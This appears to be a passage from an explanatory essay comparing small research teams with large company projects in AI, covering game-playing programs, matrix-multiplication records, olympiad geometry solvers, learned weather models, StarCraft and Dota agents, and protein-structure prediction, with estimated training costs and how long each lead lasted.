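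Training compute is a poor measure of what these projects cost. An hour on a desktop costs almost nothing, but a tracking system, a flying hall, replacement drones and several years of engineering cost much more. The results show that a university laboratory can beat champions at a physical task, but they do not show that a hobbyist with a graphics card could have done so.

### Hardware, simulators and predecessors

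Better hardware explains part of Ataraxos's saving over DeepNash. By the manufacturers' figures, an H100 can do about eight times as much arithmetic per hour as a third-generation TPU chip, or roughly six times as much per dollar at the prices Sokota and colleagues used. If each of DeepNash's "nodes" was one TPU chip, as the price implies, a factor of roughly 60 to 90 remains to be explained. The estimate is rough because real programs rarely reach a chip's top speed. Most of the remaining saving probably came from the learning method, since Ataraxos used far fewer training examples.

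The Generals.io project's new simulator ran about 78 times as fast as the old one on the same ordinary processor. Moving it to an H200 made it another 63 times faster, reaching 42.8 million turns a second. Part of the improvement therefore came from better programming, which needs skill more than money.

The final run used about 40 billion turns. The old simulator would have needed about 52 days to produce them, which would have made the project impractical. The new simulator is thousands of times faster and could produce them in about 16 minutes with random moves. The run still took a week because the neural network had to choose the moves and learn from them.

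This kind of speed is possible only when programmers can write down the rules exactly. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded games in their simulator, and every board matched the original. A drone laboratory can't check its simulator as thoroughly, so Swift's designers needed real flights.

Ataraxos also drew on earlier research. Its learning rule came from a 2023 paper by Sokota and others, including Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus, and Marc Lanctot, who worked on DeepNash. Its search method came from a 2024 paper by Brown, KataGo's creator David Wu, and others. Some people had worked on both the industrial and the small projects, so the teams were less distinct than their sizes suggest.

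The Generals.io group borrowed even more directly, adapting its network from Ataraxos's published code and copying the filtering, the averaging and some of the numerical settings. Two of its three members, Viliam Lisý and Martin Schmid, had also worked on DeepStack. The group published its own code too. By the time Straka wrote his account, other people were building on that code and his program had fallen to second place on the ladder.

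Ataraxos built on earlier work, but it was not a replication, because no earlier program had beaten the best Stratego players. DeepMind's large team and budget had not been enough to do so with the methods of 2022. Ataraxos's win is therefore stronger evidence against the big-team explanation than a win in a game no company had attempted. But DeepMind was no longer maintaining its program when Ataraxos overtook it. The evidence against Christiano's view would be stronger if the six researchers had won while a large, well-funded team was still working on the game.

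## Comparison in science: small teams and industrial projects in mathematics and weather forecasting

A small team and a group at Google published within a year of each other on each of three scientific problems: finding fast ways to multiply matrices, solving geometry questions from mathematics competitions, and forecasting global weather.

Mathematics and weather forecasting have no champion to beat, so researchers compare results in other ways. In matrix multiplication, they try to beat the record for the fewest multiplications used for matrices of a given size, and a computer can check each claim exactly. In competition geometry, a program either proves the required result or fails, and researchers compare its score with those of past medallists. Weather forecasters compare average errors, and a new method has to beat physical models that scientists have been improving for decades.

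A published record is also easier to build on than a strong game program, because a rival can start from it and look for one small improvement. It therefore matters who published first and what the second team started with.

### Counting multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To get one entry of the product of two matrices, you take a row of the first and a column of the second, multiply their entries in pairs and add the results. The product of two 2×2 matrices has four entries, each of which takes two multiplications to compute this way, for a total of eight.

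In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. He multiplied sums of entries, so that one multiplication could contribute to several entries of the answer. Two of his seven products are

m2 = (a21 + a22) × b11

m4 = a22 × (b21 − b11)

where a21 is the number in row 2 and column 1 of the first matrix. They add up to a21 × b11 + a22 × b21, which is the bottom-left entry of the answer. Strassen used m2 again for the bottom-right entry and m4 again for the top-left one.

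His method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, which is not worthwhile for ordinary numbers. But the entries can themselves be matrices, and multiplying two large matrices takes far more work than adding them. Splitting each 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks and using the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, using it at all twelve levels takes about a fifth of the usual number of multiplications.

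A method that multiplies n×n matrices with R multiplications can be used to multiply N×N matrices with work that grows roughly as N to the power log R / log n. This exponent is 3 for the standard method and about 2.807 for Strassen's.

### AlphaTensor

Thirteen DeepMind researchers turned the search for such methods into a single-player game, played by a program they called AlphaTensor (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*). The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that encodes everything the answer must contain. On each move, the player writes down one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the table. The player loses a point on every move, and the game ends when only zeros are left, so a player who clears the table in 47 moves has found a method with 47 multiplications.

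AlphaTensor learned the game through a version of the AlphaZero loop. Most versions of the game have more than 10^12 moves at each step, compared with hundreds in Go, so AlphaTensor's neural network samples a small number of moves instead of rating them all. It also trained on five million puzzles with known solutions. These were easy to produce by starting with the solution, a random set of multiplications, and adding up their contributions to get the puzzle.

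Training took about a week on 64 cores of Google's third-generation TPU chips, while 1,600 copies of the program played games on fourth-generation chips. If each copy used one chip, the games alone took about 269,000 chip-hours, which would cost more than half a million dollars at two dollars per chip-hour. The published results came from several such runs.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the record for 5×5 matrices from 98 to 96. Another very small team, Sedoglavic and Smirnov (2021), had set the record of 98, and one of them worked at Russia's Federal Center of Forensic Science. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's best-known improvement was for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix, from 80 multiplications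 to 76.

### The reply from Linz

Within days, two mathematicians at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, lowered the 5×5 record again, to 95 multiplications. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵*, transformed DeepMind's method, which they named after the initials of its thirteen authors, until one multiplication became unnecessary. They also found a new way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, starting from the standard method, which uses 64.

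They explained their technique two months later. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, write each multiplication as a triple (A, B, C). A is a sum of entries from the first matrix, B is a sum of entries from the second, and C lists where in the answer to add the product A × B. When two triples share a part, a "flip" replaces them with two others that have the same total effect:

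(A, B, C) + (A, B′, C′) = (A, B + B′, C) + (A, B′, C′ − C)

The first triple on the right adds A × B′ to the places in C, where it doesn't belong, and the second subtracts it again. A flip doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, but it changes which triples have parts in common. Repeated flips can eventually produce three triples such as (A, B, C), (A, B′, C′) and (A, B + B′, C″). The third product is the sum of the first two, so the computer can skip it and add the first two products to the places in C″ as well.

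The search makes random flips and checks after each one whether it can drop a multiplication. On an ordinary computer, it can make 100 million flips within minutes and needs almost no memory. For 3×3 matrices, more than 95 percent of walks of ten million flips reduced the standard 27 multiplications to 23, the record since 1976. None reached 22, and nobody knows whether 22 is possible. For larger matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer collected 20,000 methods for each number of multiplications and started new walks from them.

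| Matrices | Arithmetic | Earlier record | AlphaTensor | Kauers and Moosbauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | Any | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 | Ordinary | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 4×4 times 4×5 | Ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5×5 | Ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

The 95 attracted the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence for the small team. Their search reached only 97 modulo 2 when it started from the standard method, one more than AlphaTensor. When they started from DeepMind's 96, they reached 95 within seconds. The 47 is a replication, since they already knew 47 was possible. The 62 and the 97 in ordinary arithmetic were new records, and neither relied on DeepMind's methods.

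DeepMind (2022) described AlphaTensor as "surpassing the realm of human intuition". A random walk, which doesn't use intuition either, also reached 47 multiplications on a borrowed computer. Researchers in the years just before AlphaTensor therefore had enough computing power to find 47. They lacked a good search method or hadn't looked hard at arithmetic modulo 2.

With its larger budget, DeepMind set the first 4×4 record and built a more general program. When the researchers rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on a particular chip instead of for using few multiplications, it found methods that ran faster on that chip than Strassen's. It also found a better way to multiply certain matrices by a vector. Flip graphs cost less and gave better results for several matrix sizes.

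### Matrix records since 2022

The two approaches have since broken each other's records. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. Unlike AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method, it does not depend on arithmetic modulo 2.

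An older method by Shmuel Winograd also uses 48 multiplications, but Fawzi and colleagues had pointed out that it requires a × b to equal b × a. This doesn't generally hold for matrices, so the method can't be applied to blocks.

Outsiders quickly improved on AlphaEvolve's result. In June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. It also used a change of coordinates to remove them from another AlphaEvolve method, which multiplies 3×4 by 4×7 matrices. The method in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) works in any number system that contains one half and combines the 48 multiplications with 204 simpler operations. The paper doesn't claim that the method runs faster on a computer.

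For larger matrices, flip graphs have done better. Moosbauer and Poole, in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025), searched only symmetrical methods, which leaves far fewer to examine. Using computers at the universities of Warwick and Linz, they cut the record number of multiplications from 97 to 93 for 5×5 matrices and from 160 to 153 for 6×6 matrices. Neither method beats Strassen's when applied repeatedly to large matrices, though the 6×6 method's exponent is higher by less than 0.001 and would have been lower than Strassen's with one fewer multiplication.

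Later flip-graph searches found many methods that do beat Strassen's exponent. *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (2023) had added a step that temporarily makes a method longer, so a walk can escape a dead end. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) let walks move between matrices of different sizes. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) combined this with a way to build large methods from small ones and found 23 new methods that beat Strassen's exponent, bringing the known total to 52. Its search program is free to download.

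For 3×3 matrices, neither approach has got below 23 multiplications. Researchers have instead reduced the number of additions, from 60 to 52 in the works cited in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026).

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a more theoretical question, how slowly the work of multiplying matrices can grow as their size increases without limit. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that calculates a bound on the exponent of that growth. Each version took about five hours to run on one GPU, so the calculation was cheap, though the language model behind AlphaEvolve was not. The small teams' claim holds for 5×5 and 6×6 matrices, but DeepMind reached both 4×4 records first.

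### Geometry on a laptop

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics competition for school students. Its geometry problems are hard for computers because a proof often needs a point that isn't in the original figure. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, you can mark the midpoint of the third side and compare the two halves. Harder problems have too many possible points to try them all.

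AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, combines two programs. A symbolic engine uses fixed rules to list everything that follows from the known facts. If that doesn't prove the theorem, a neural network suggests an extra point and the engine tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a set that has since become the standard test. Its developers reported that an older algebraic method, invented by Wu Wen-tsun in the 1970s, solved 10.

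Wu's method replaces the figure with coordinates and equations. Take a right-angled triangle with corners at A = (0, 0), B = (b, 0) and C = (0, c), and let M = (x, y) be the midpoint of the longest side, BC. The definition of M gives two equations, 2x − b = 0 and 2y − c = 0. Suppose we want to prove that M is as far from A as from B. The difference between the squared distances is

(x² + y²) − ((x − b)² + y²) = b × (2x − b)

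The right-hand side is a multiple of 2x − b, which is zero, so the distances are equal. Wu's method does this kind of division systematically, removing one unknown at a time, without having to guess an extra point. If the remainder is zero, the theorem is true, apart from special cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

Sinha and colleagues retested the method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), and it solved 15 of the 30 problems. Combined with older rule-based programs that work out angles, ratios and distances, it solved 21 on a laptop without a GPU. Each problem had a five-minute limit, so the whole test took at most two and a half hours.

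| Method | Neural network | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as AlphaGeometry's developers reported | No | 10 |
| Wu's method, tested again | No | 15 |
| Wu's method with older rule-based programs | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Yes | 27 |

Sinha and colleagues showed that much of AlphaGeometry's apparent lead came from a weak test of the older method, although their program on a laptop did not match AlphaGeometry. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, which raised the combined score to 27. The researchers called this the first result by an AI method to outperform an IMO gold medallist, but it required DeepMind's program as well as theirs.

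Another project without a neural network did overtake AlphaGeometry in late 2025. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes HAGeo, which chooses extra points by hand-written rules and runs on ordinary processors. It solved 28 of the 30 problems. Even choosing the points at random reached silver-medal level. HAGeo used little compute, but some of the work came from interns at Microsoft, so it was not entirely an outsiders' project.

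DeepMind had meanwhile improved its program. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) used a larger set of 50 problems, covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024. The new system solved 42, but only 16 with its symbolic engine alone. Extra points therefore make a large difference, and HAGeo's result suggests that a neural network isn't the only good way to choose them.

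HAGeo solved only three more problems than the first AlphaGeometry, and all 30 problems in the test had been public for years. People who write rules by hand can adjust them to suit a familiar set of problems, even unintentionally. HAGeo's developers assembled a new set of 409 problems, which is a better test. They report that TongGeometry, a program that learns to guide its search, solved all 30 of the original problems, but they note that its technical details remain unavailable.

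The ideas behind Wu's method and the rule-based programs are decades older than AlphaGeometry, but DeepMind was the first to solve 25 of the 30 problems. Its budget bought a lead in accuracy on that set that lasted less than two years. AlphaGeometry's step-by-step reasoning also resembles a textbook proof. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), the TongGeometry paper, points out that Wu's algebra is of little interest to human readers and can take a lot of time and memory.

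### One author's weather model

A conventional weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates what happens next from the laws of physics. Ryan Keisler replaced that calculation with a neural network in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a paper he wrote alone. His network uses a global grid with points one degree apart, or about 111 kilometres at the equator. At each point, it tracks six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at 13 levels of the atmosphere.

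*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a standard comparison of learned weather models, describes how the network works:

1. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago.
2. It transfers both from the latitude and longitude grid to a more even mesh based on an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces.
3. Each point on the mesh repeatedly exchanges information with its neighbours.
4. The network converts the result back to the original grid as a forecast for six hours ahead.
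5. It uses that forecast as the input for the next six hours, and so on.

During training, Keisler measured the total error over up to 12 of these steps, or three days, so the network learned to keep small errors from growing.

Keisler's forecasts were better than those of earlier learned models and about as good as those of the two leading physical models, one from the U.S. government and the other from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Keisler limited this claim to details no finer than one degree of latitude and longitude, and to forecasts that started from reconstructed past weather. Such a reconstruction can include measurements taken after the forecast's starting time, which a live forecast wouldn't have.

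Ten months later, 18 researchers at Google and DeepMind published a larger model of the same kind. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) used a quarter-degree grid, with about 16 times as many points, and predicted hundreds of quantities at each. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. *Decomposing weather forecasting into advection and convection with neural networks* (2024) calls it a "superior follow-up" to Keisler's network and reports that it outperformed ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, one of the most accurate in the world.

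Keisler, working alone, forecast global weather with a graph network before Google DeepMind did. GraphCast, the company's later model, kept the graph network and the chain of six-hour steps but worked at a larger scale. Keisler had adapted his network from a 2021 design by Tobias Pfaff and colleagues at DeepMind, who used it to simulate objects such as cloth. Three of Pfaff's co-authors later worked on GraphCast.

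Keisler's work shows that one person could roughly match the leading physical models on a coarse grid, but of these two projects only GraphCast, the larger one, beat them. GraphCast's extra resources made its forecasts more detailed and accurate, and allowed them to cover more quantities. Both networks run much faster than a physical model, so speed was not the main gain from the larger project.

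The order of events fits Christiano's view fairly well. One person did well while few people were working on the problem, and a company overtook him once the value of the approach was clear.

### Cheap weather models since GraphCast

Several later groups have tried to get similar results for less money. *Modernizing CNN-based Weather Forecast Model towards Higher Computational Efficiency* (2025) introduced KAI-α, which trained in about 12 hours on one GPU. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $24. According to the paper, training large models such as GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather took up to 192 GPUs or several weeks.

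KAI-α's developers call its performance comparable to that of the large models, but it forecasts in one-day steps. GraphCast uses six-hour steps, so it can follow a storm much more closely. The $24, like Pluribus's $144, covers only the final run.

The models in *Hierarchical Graph Networks for Accurate Weather Forecasting via Lightweight Training* (2025) need one pass through the training data on a single GPU. But they start from an already trained network, and training from scratch takes about 100 times as much computation. Their grid is also coarse, with points 5.625 degrees apart, or more than 600 kilometres at the equator, while GraphCast's grid has about 500 times as many points.

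ASTRA, a South Korean model with the same quarter-degree grid as GraphCast, is a stronger example of what a small team can do. Its paper, *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention* (2026), has two authors, one of whom developed the model, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Quarter-degree forecasting therefore no longer requires a large team. ASTRA also produces sets of 50 different forecasts, which show how uncertain the weather is.

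At the other extreme, *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) used more than 430,000 GPU-hours to compare models of different sizes. At two dollars per GPU-hour, these experiments would cost about $860,000.

### The archive behind the forecasts

All of these weather models, cheap and expensive, were trained on the same archive, ERA5. ECMWF, funded by European governments, produces the archive, and the European Union's Copernicus programme distributes it for free. It covers global weather from 1940 to the present (*From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, 2026). In *FourCastNet 3* (2025), NVIDIA's developers thank ECMWF for releasing ERA5 and "enabling this line of research".

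ERA5 combines measurements with estimates, because weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps that ECMWF has to fill. *HealDA* (2026) explains that ECMWF does this in 12-hour windows. For each window, a computer looks for the starting state that best fits both the measurements and a short forecast from ECMWF's own physical model. The networks that compete with physical models were therefore trained on data that a physical model helped create.

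This public subsidy makes small projects possible, though it doesn't favour small teams over large ones, since Google downloads the same files. The WeatherBench 2 project supplies the data in a form ready for training, which saves a newcomer weeks of preparation. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, on a public archive that scientists had spent decades building.

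The matrix and geometry projects needed no comparable archive, because a computer can generate its own mathematical examples and check its own answers. Self-play cannot produce records of past weather, so KAI-α could be trained for $24 only because governments had already paid for decades of measurements and for the model that connects them.

Some researchers are trying to depend less on ECMWF. HealDA estimates the current state of the atmosphere directly from measurements in under a second, so a forecast can start without a physical model. Its training took about 1,600 GPU-hours, or $3,200 at $2 an hour. But its training target was ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather.

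## Contrary cases: superhuman results that first came from large projects

Keisler forecast global weather with a graph network before Google did, and Ataraxos beat a champion who had beaten DeepMind's program. These cases are easy to find because the small teams published their successes. Small teams had also worked for years on Go, StarCraft and protein structure, but in each field a large project overtook them all. In Dota 2, a large project won with published methods.

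### Go before AlphaGo

The best Go programs of 2014, such as Fuego, Pachi and Crazy Stone, came from universities and individual programmers. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) describes them as playing like very strong amateurs but still behind professionals. All three used Monte Carlo tree search without a neural network. Crazy Stone's programmer, Rémi Coulom, had introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006.

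Other small groups trained programs to predict expert moves, raising accuracy from 25 percent in 2003 to 41 percent in 2013, but these programs played poorly on their own. Clark and Storkey, of the University of Edinburgh, reached 44.4 percent on one collection of games with a deep neural network that took four days to train. Training it on every position in all eight orientations would have taken almost a month, so they built the board's symmetry into the network instead. The network consistently beat GNU Go, an older program, and won some games against Fuego. Larger networks were almost always more accurate, and Clark and Storkey concluded that they had not reached the limit of scaling up.

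In the same month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55 percent accuracy with a larger, 12-layer network. Without any search, the network matched a program that simulated two million positions per move. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because Clark and Storkey withheld the previous moves from their network, and those make the next move easier to predict. Maddison's group had only four members, one at the University of Toronto and three at Google, but it had the backing of a large company. Three of the four became the first three authors on the AlphaGo paper.

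### What AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero used

AlphaGo combined a move-prediction network with tree search and a second network that estimated who would win. Schraudolph and colleagues had trained an evaluation network by self-play in the 1990s, but on a small board and with weak results. DeepMind's researchers first trained their full-board evaluation network on human games, but it memorised the results of particular games instead of learning to judge positions. They solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. At 200 moves a game, generating those games took about six billion evaluations of the move network, which was a lot of computation for a university laboratory in 2015 but a modest amount for Google.

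DeepMind's 2016 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo has 20 authors, but the training it describes was fairly cheap. DeepMind used 50 GPUs for three weeks to train move prediction, a day to improve the result through self-play, and a week to train the value network. That is about four GPU-years, or $70,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, compared with 74 GPU-years for ELF OpenGo. The estimate excludes the self-play games for the value network, failed experiments and salaries. It also covers only the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and DeepMind trained AlphaGo further before the match with Lee Sedol.

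KataGo's second run took 1.4 GPU-years, about a third as much GPU time as that first AlphaGo. It probably did more arithmetic, though, because its GPUs were several times faster. KataGo also became much stronger and trained without human games.

The version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines used 176 GPUs and 1,202 processor cores to play, according to *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020). Hardware explains only part of its strength, because a single-machine version with eight GPUs won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

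AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned without human games and needed far more self-play. In its first three days it played 4.9 million games with 1,600 playouts per move, or about 1.6 trillion network evaluations, assuming 200 moves a game. That is about 50 times as many as KataGo's first run needed to reach strong professional level, although AlphaGo Zero was stronger by then. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

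A small team also came up with AlphaGo Zero's central idea, using tree search to produce better moves for the network to imitate. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber of University College London published a method called Expert Iteration, or ExIt, five months before AlphaGo Zero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) name ExIt alongside AlphaGo Zero in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The London group used ExIt to beat a strong program at Hex, a simpler board game, on a small board, but DeepMind was the first to use the idea to produce a superhuman Go player.

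### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are real-time strategy games, in which players act continuously and see only part of the map. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Each plays one of three races, which have different units. In Dota 2, two teams of five play against each other, and each player controls one hero.

Programmers had run competitions for StarCraft programs since 2010. Most of the programs used hand-written rules and search, and none had reached a competitive human level. DeepMind's *StarCraft II* (2017) introduced a training environment built with Blizzard, the game's publisher, and reported agents that played at about a novice's level on small practice tasks.

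DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021). It then trained in a league of agents, which DeepMind used to stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies. The main agents played against every agent in the league. "Main exploiters" trained to exploit weaknesses in the current main agents, and "league exploiters" trained to exploit weaknesses in the whole league. DeepMind regularly saved copies of all of them as future opponents, so the main agents kept facing both old and new strategies.

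The league had 12 agents in training and ran 192,000 matches at once. According to Han and colleagues, it used 3,072 cores of Google's third-generation TPU chips and 50,400 CPU cores for 44 days. Each chip has two cores, so the total is about 1.6 million chip-hours and 53 million CPU core-hours. At $2 per chip-hour and $0.03 per CPU core-hour, that would cost about $4.8 million.

In January 2019, an early version of DeepMind's StarCraft II system, AlphaStar, beat two professionals by five games to none each, then lost another game to one of them. The final version played under tighter limits and reached Grandmaster, the top league on Blizzard's public server. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) claims that the system was the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. Grandmaster is well above nearly all players but below the best professionals, so AlphaStar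 was not superhuman in the sense used here.

OpenAI Five has a better claim to superhuman play, though only in a restricted version of Dota 2 that allowed 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out some items. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, which an equally strong team would do a quarter of the time. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it.

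OpenAI Five is unusually clear evidence for the importance of scale because its developers, Berner and colleagues, claimed no new learning method and wrote that the key was to scale up existing techniques. They trained the network through self-play with a standard algorithm, using 512 to 1,536 GPUs over 180 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost between $4 million and $13 million, excluding the machines that played the games. The program lost to professionals in August 2018, and OpenAI attributed the later victory mainly to eight times as much training compute.

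Part of the expense came from running the games. The Generals.io group could rewrite its game's rules as a very fast simulator. Dota 2's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so OpenAI had to run the real game, which it slowed to about half normal speed to fit more games on each machine. A better learning method reduces the number of games a program needs but doesn't reduce the computation each game takes.

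### Cheaper StarCraft programs

The first cheaper rival soon followed, when Wang and Peng (2019, *SCC*) demonstrated a StarCraft program that played at a competitive human level that December. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020), which describes the program in full, has 12 authors, all at the Beijing company inspir.ai. They took their main ideas from DeepMind's first announcement of AlphaStar and worked out many details themselves. Each SCC agent trained on 1,000 simultaneous games, compared with AlphaStar's 16,000, and gained 30 years of playing experience instead of 200. It also learned from far fewer human games. In one test, imitating 4,638 games worked about as well against the built-in computer opponent as imitating 105,034.

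In June 2020, SCC beat each of two Chinese professionals two games to none. A player of equal skill would win all four games about 6 percent of the time. SCC played only one race, on one map, against opponents using the same race, and its developers set no explicit limit on how fast it could act.

Tencent's TStarBot-X is a better test of whether people can simply copy a large project with less computing. Han and colleagues first reproduced AlphaStar's league while processing training data at about a thirtieth of its rate. The copy failed, as the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks and the rest of the league showed little variety. They then added new kinds of exploiters and hand-written rules about which units counter which. The improved program won 35 of 36 games against four strong amateurs, two of them Grandmasters.

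Even this reduced effort used 144 GPUs and 13,440 processor cores for 57 days, which would cost about $950,000 at the same rates. AlphaStar cost about five times as much, but it learned all three races, while TStarBot-X learned only one. Per race, AlphaStar cost less than twice as much.

ROA-Star, a later Tencent program, had the most thorough test against humans. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues had three professionals play 20 games each against it and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star drew 10–10 with two of them and beat the third 12–8. Its win rate started high and fell as they learned how it played. An equally skilled player would win at least 32 of the 60 games about 35 percent of the time, so the result supports parity with these professionals, though Huang and colleagues call the program superhuman.

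The ROA-Star paper's own figures don't support its claim that ROA-Star used "orders of magnitude less resources than AlphaStar". Each ROA-Star agent used 64 GPUs for 50 days, while each AlphaStar agent used 128 TPU chips of roughly the same speed for 44 days. ROA-Star also used slightly more CPU cores than AlphaStar.

The Chinese company SenseTime says its program DI-star matched top professionals after five weeks of training. The former Chinese champion who endorsed the program works for SenseTime.

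Programs trained on very small budgets have remained far weaker. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) reports agents that took days to train and could compete with only some of StarCraft II's built-in opponents. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft II* describes another low-budget program, which Huang and colleagues credit with beating the built-in AI. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how to train a program within hours on one GPU, but for a much simpler game. No low-budget program has yet played StarCraft at a professional level, and every program that has reached that level came from a company.

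### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so researchers have long tried to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a blind assessment called CASP. The organisers hand out sequences whose shapes other scientists have measured but not published, then compare the predictions with the measurements.

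Much of the progress before AlphaFold came from predicting which parts of the protein chain touch. If, in many species, the amino acid at position 75 becomes smaller whenever the one at position 20 becomes larger, the two are probably next to each other in the folded protein, because one has to shrink to make room for the other. In 2017, Jinbo Xu and four colleagues, working mainly at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, published a very deep neural network that predicted these contacts much better than earlier methods. It treated the table of all pairs of positions somewhat like an image.

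In *Distance-based protein folding powered by deep learning* (2019), which he wrote alone, Xu then predicted distances instead of simple contacts. His method found the correct fold for 21 of 37 hard proteins from the 2016 assessment within four hours on a computer with 20 processors. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which also predicted distances with a deep network of this kind, came first in the 2018 assessment, ahead of Xu's small academic group.

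The competition was no longer close in 2020, when AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best method's was 2.8. DeepMind had replaced most of the first AlphaFold's design with a network that predicted a three-dimensional structure directly from sequences. Around 100 groups took part, many with decades of experience. This makes it better evidence for the big-team explanation than Go, where there were few competitors.

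The cost of the final training run can't explain the gap. The run used 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, or roughly $34,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which a large university laboratory could have paid. However, DeepMind's paper has 34 authors, and their salaries and experiments must have cost far more. DeepMind may have won because of the number of people, their skill in deep learning or their freedom to test many designs, but the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

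University groups followed within months. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold after hearing DeepMind outline its method, and published it in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but better than the other methods of 2020, and could predict some structures in ten minutes on a gaming computer. Baker's group was well funded, and the RoseTTAFold paper has more than 30 authors, many of whom supplied laboratory measurements.

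OpenFold, led from Columbia University, retrained AlphaFold 2's design in 2022 and matched its accuracy. Its developers wanted to give other researchers the training code, which DeepMind had not released, so the project doesn't show that the result could be reproduced for less money. Boltz-1, from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came closer to a cheap replication of AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. It appeared in November 2024, six months after AlphaFold 3, and its developers reported similar accuracy after about a quarter as much training.

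### How long the leads lasted

| Problem | First result | Later, cheaper version | Delay | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Go | AlphaGo, March 2016 | KataGo, June 2019 | 39 months | About 50 times, compared with ELF OpenGo |
| Beating StarCraft II professionals | AlphaStar, January 2019 | SCC, June 2020 | 17 months | One-sixteenth as many simultaneous games per agent |
| Beating Dota 2 champions | OpenAI Five, April 2019 | None known | – | – |
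| Shapes of single proteins | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 8 months | Unclear, and less accurate |
| Proteins with other molecules | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 months | About 4 times |

Only KataGo matched or beat the performance of the original large project with a very small team and a more than tenfold saving, and it took the longest to arrive. The protein groups were faster, but they were larger and saved less.

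### One person using three companies' models

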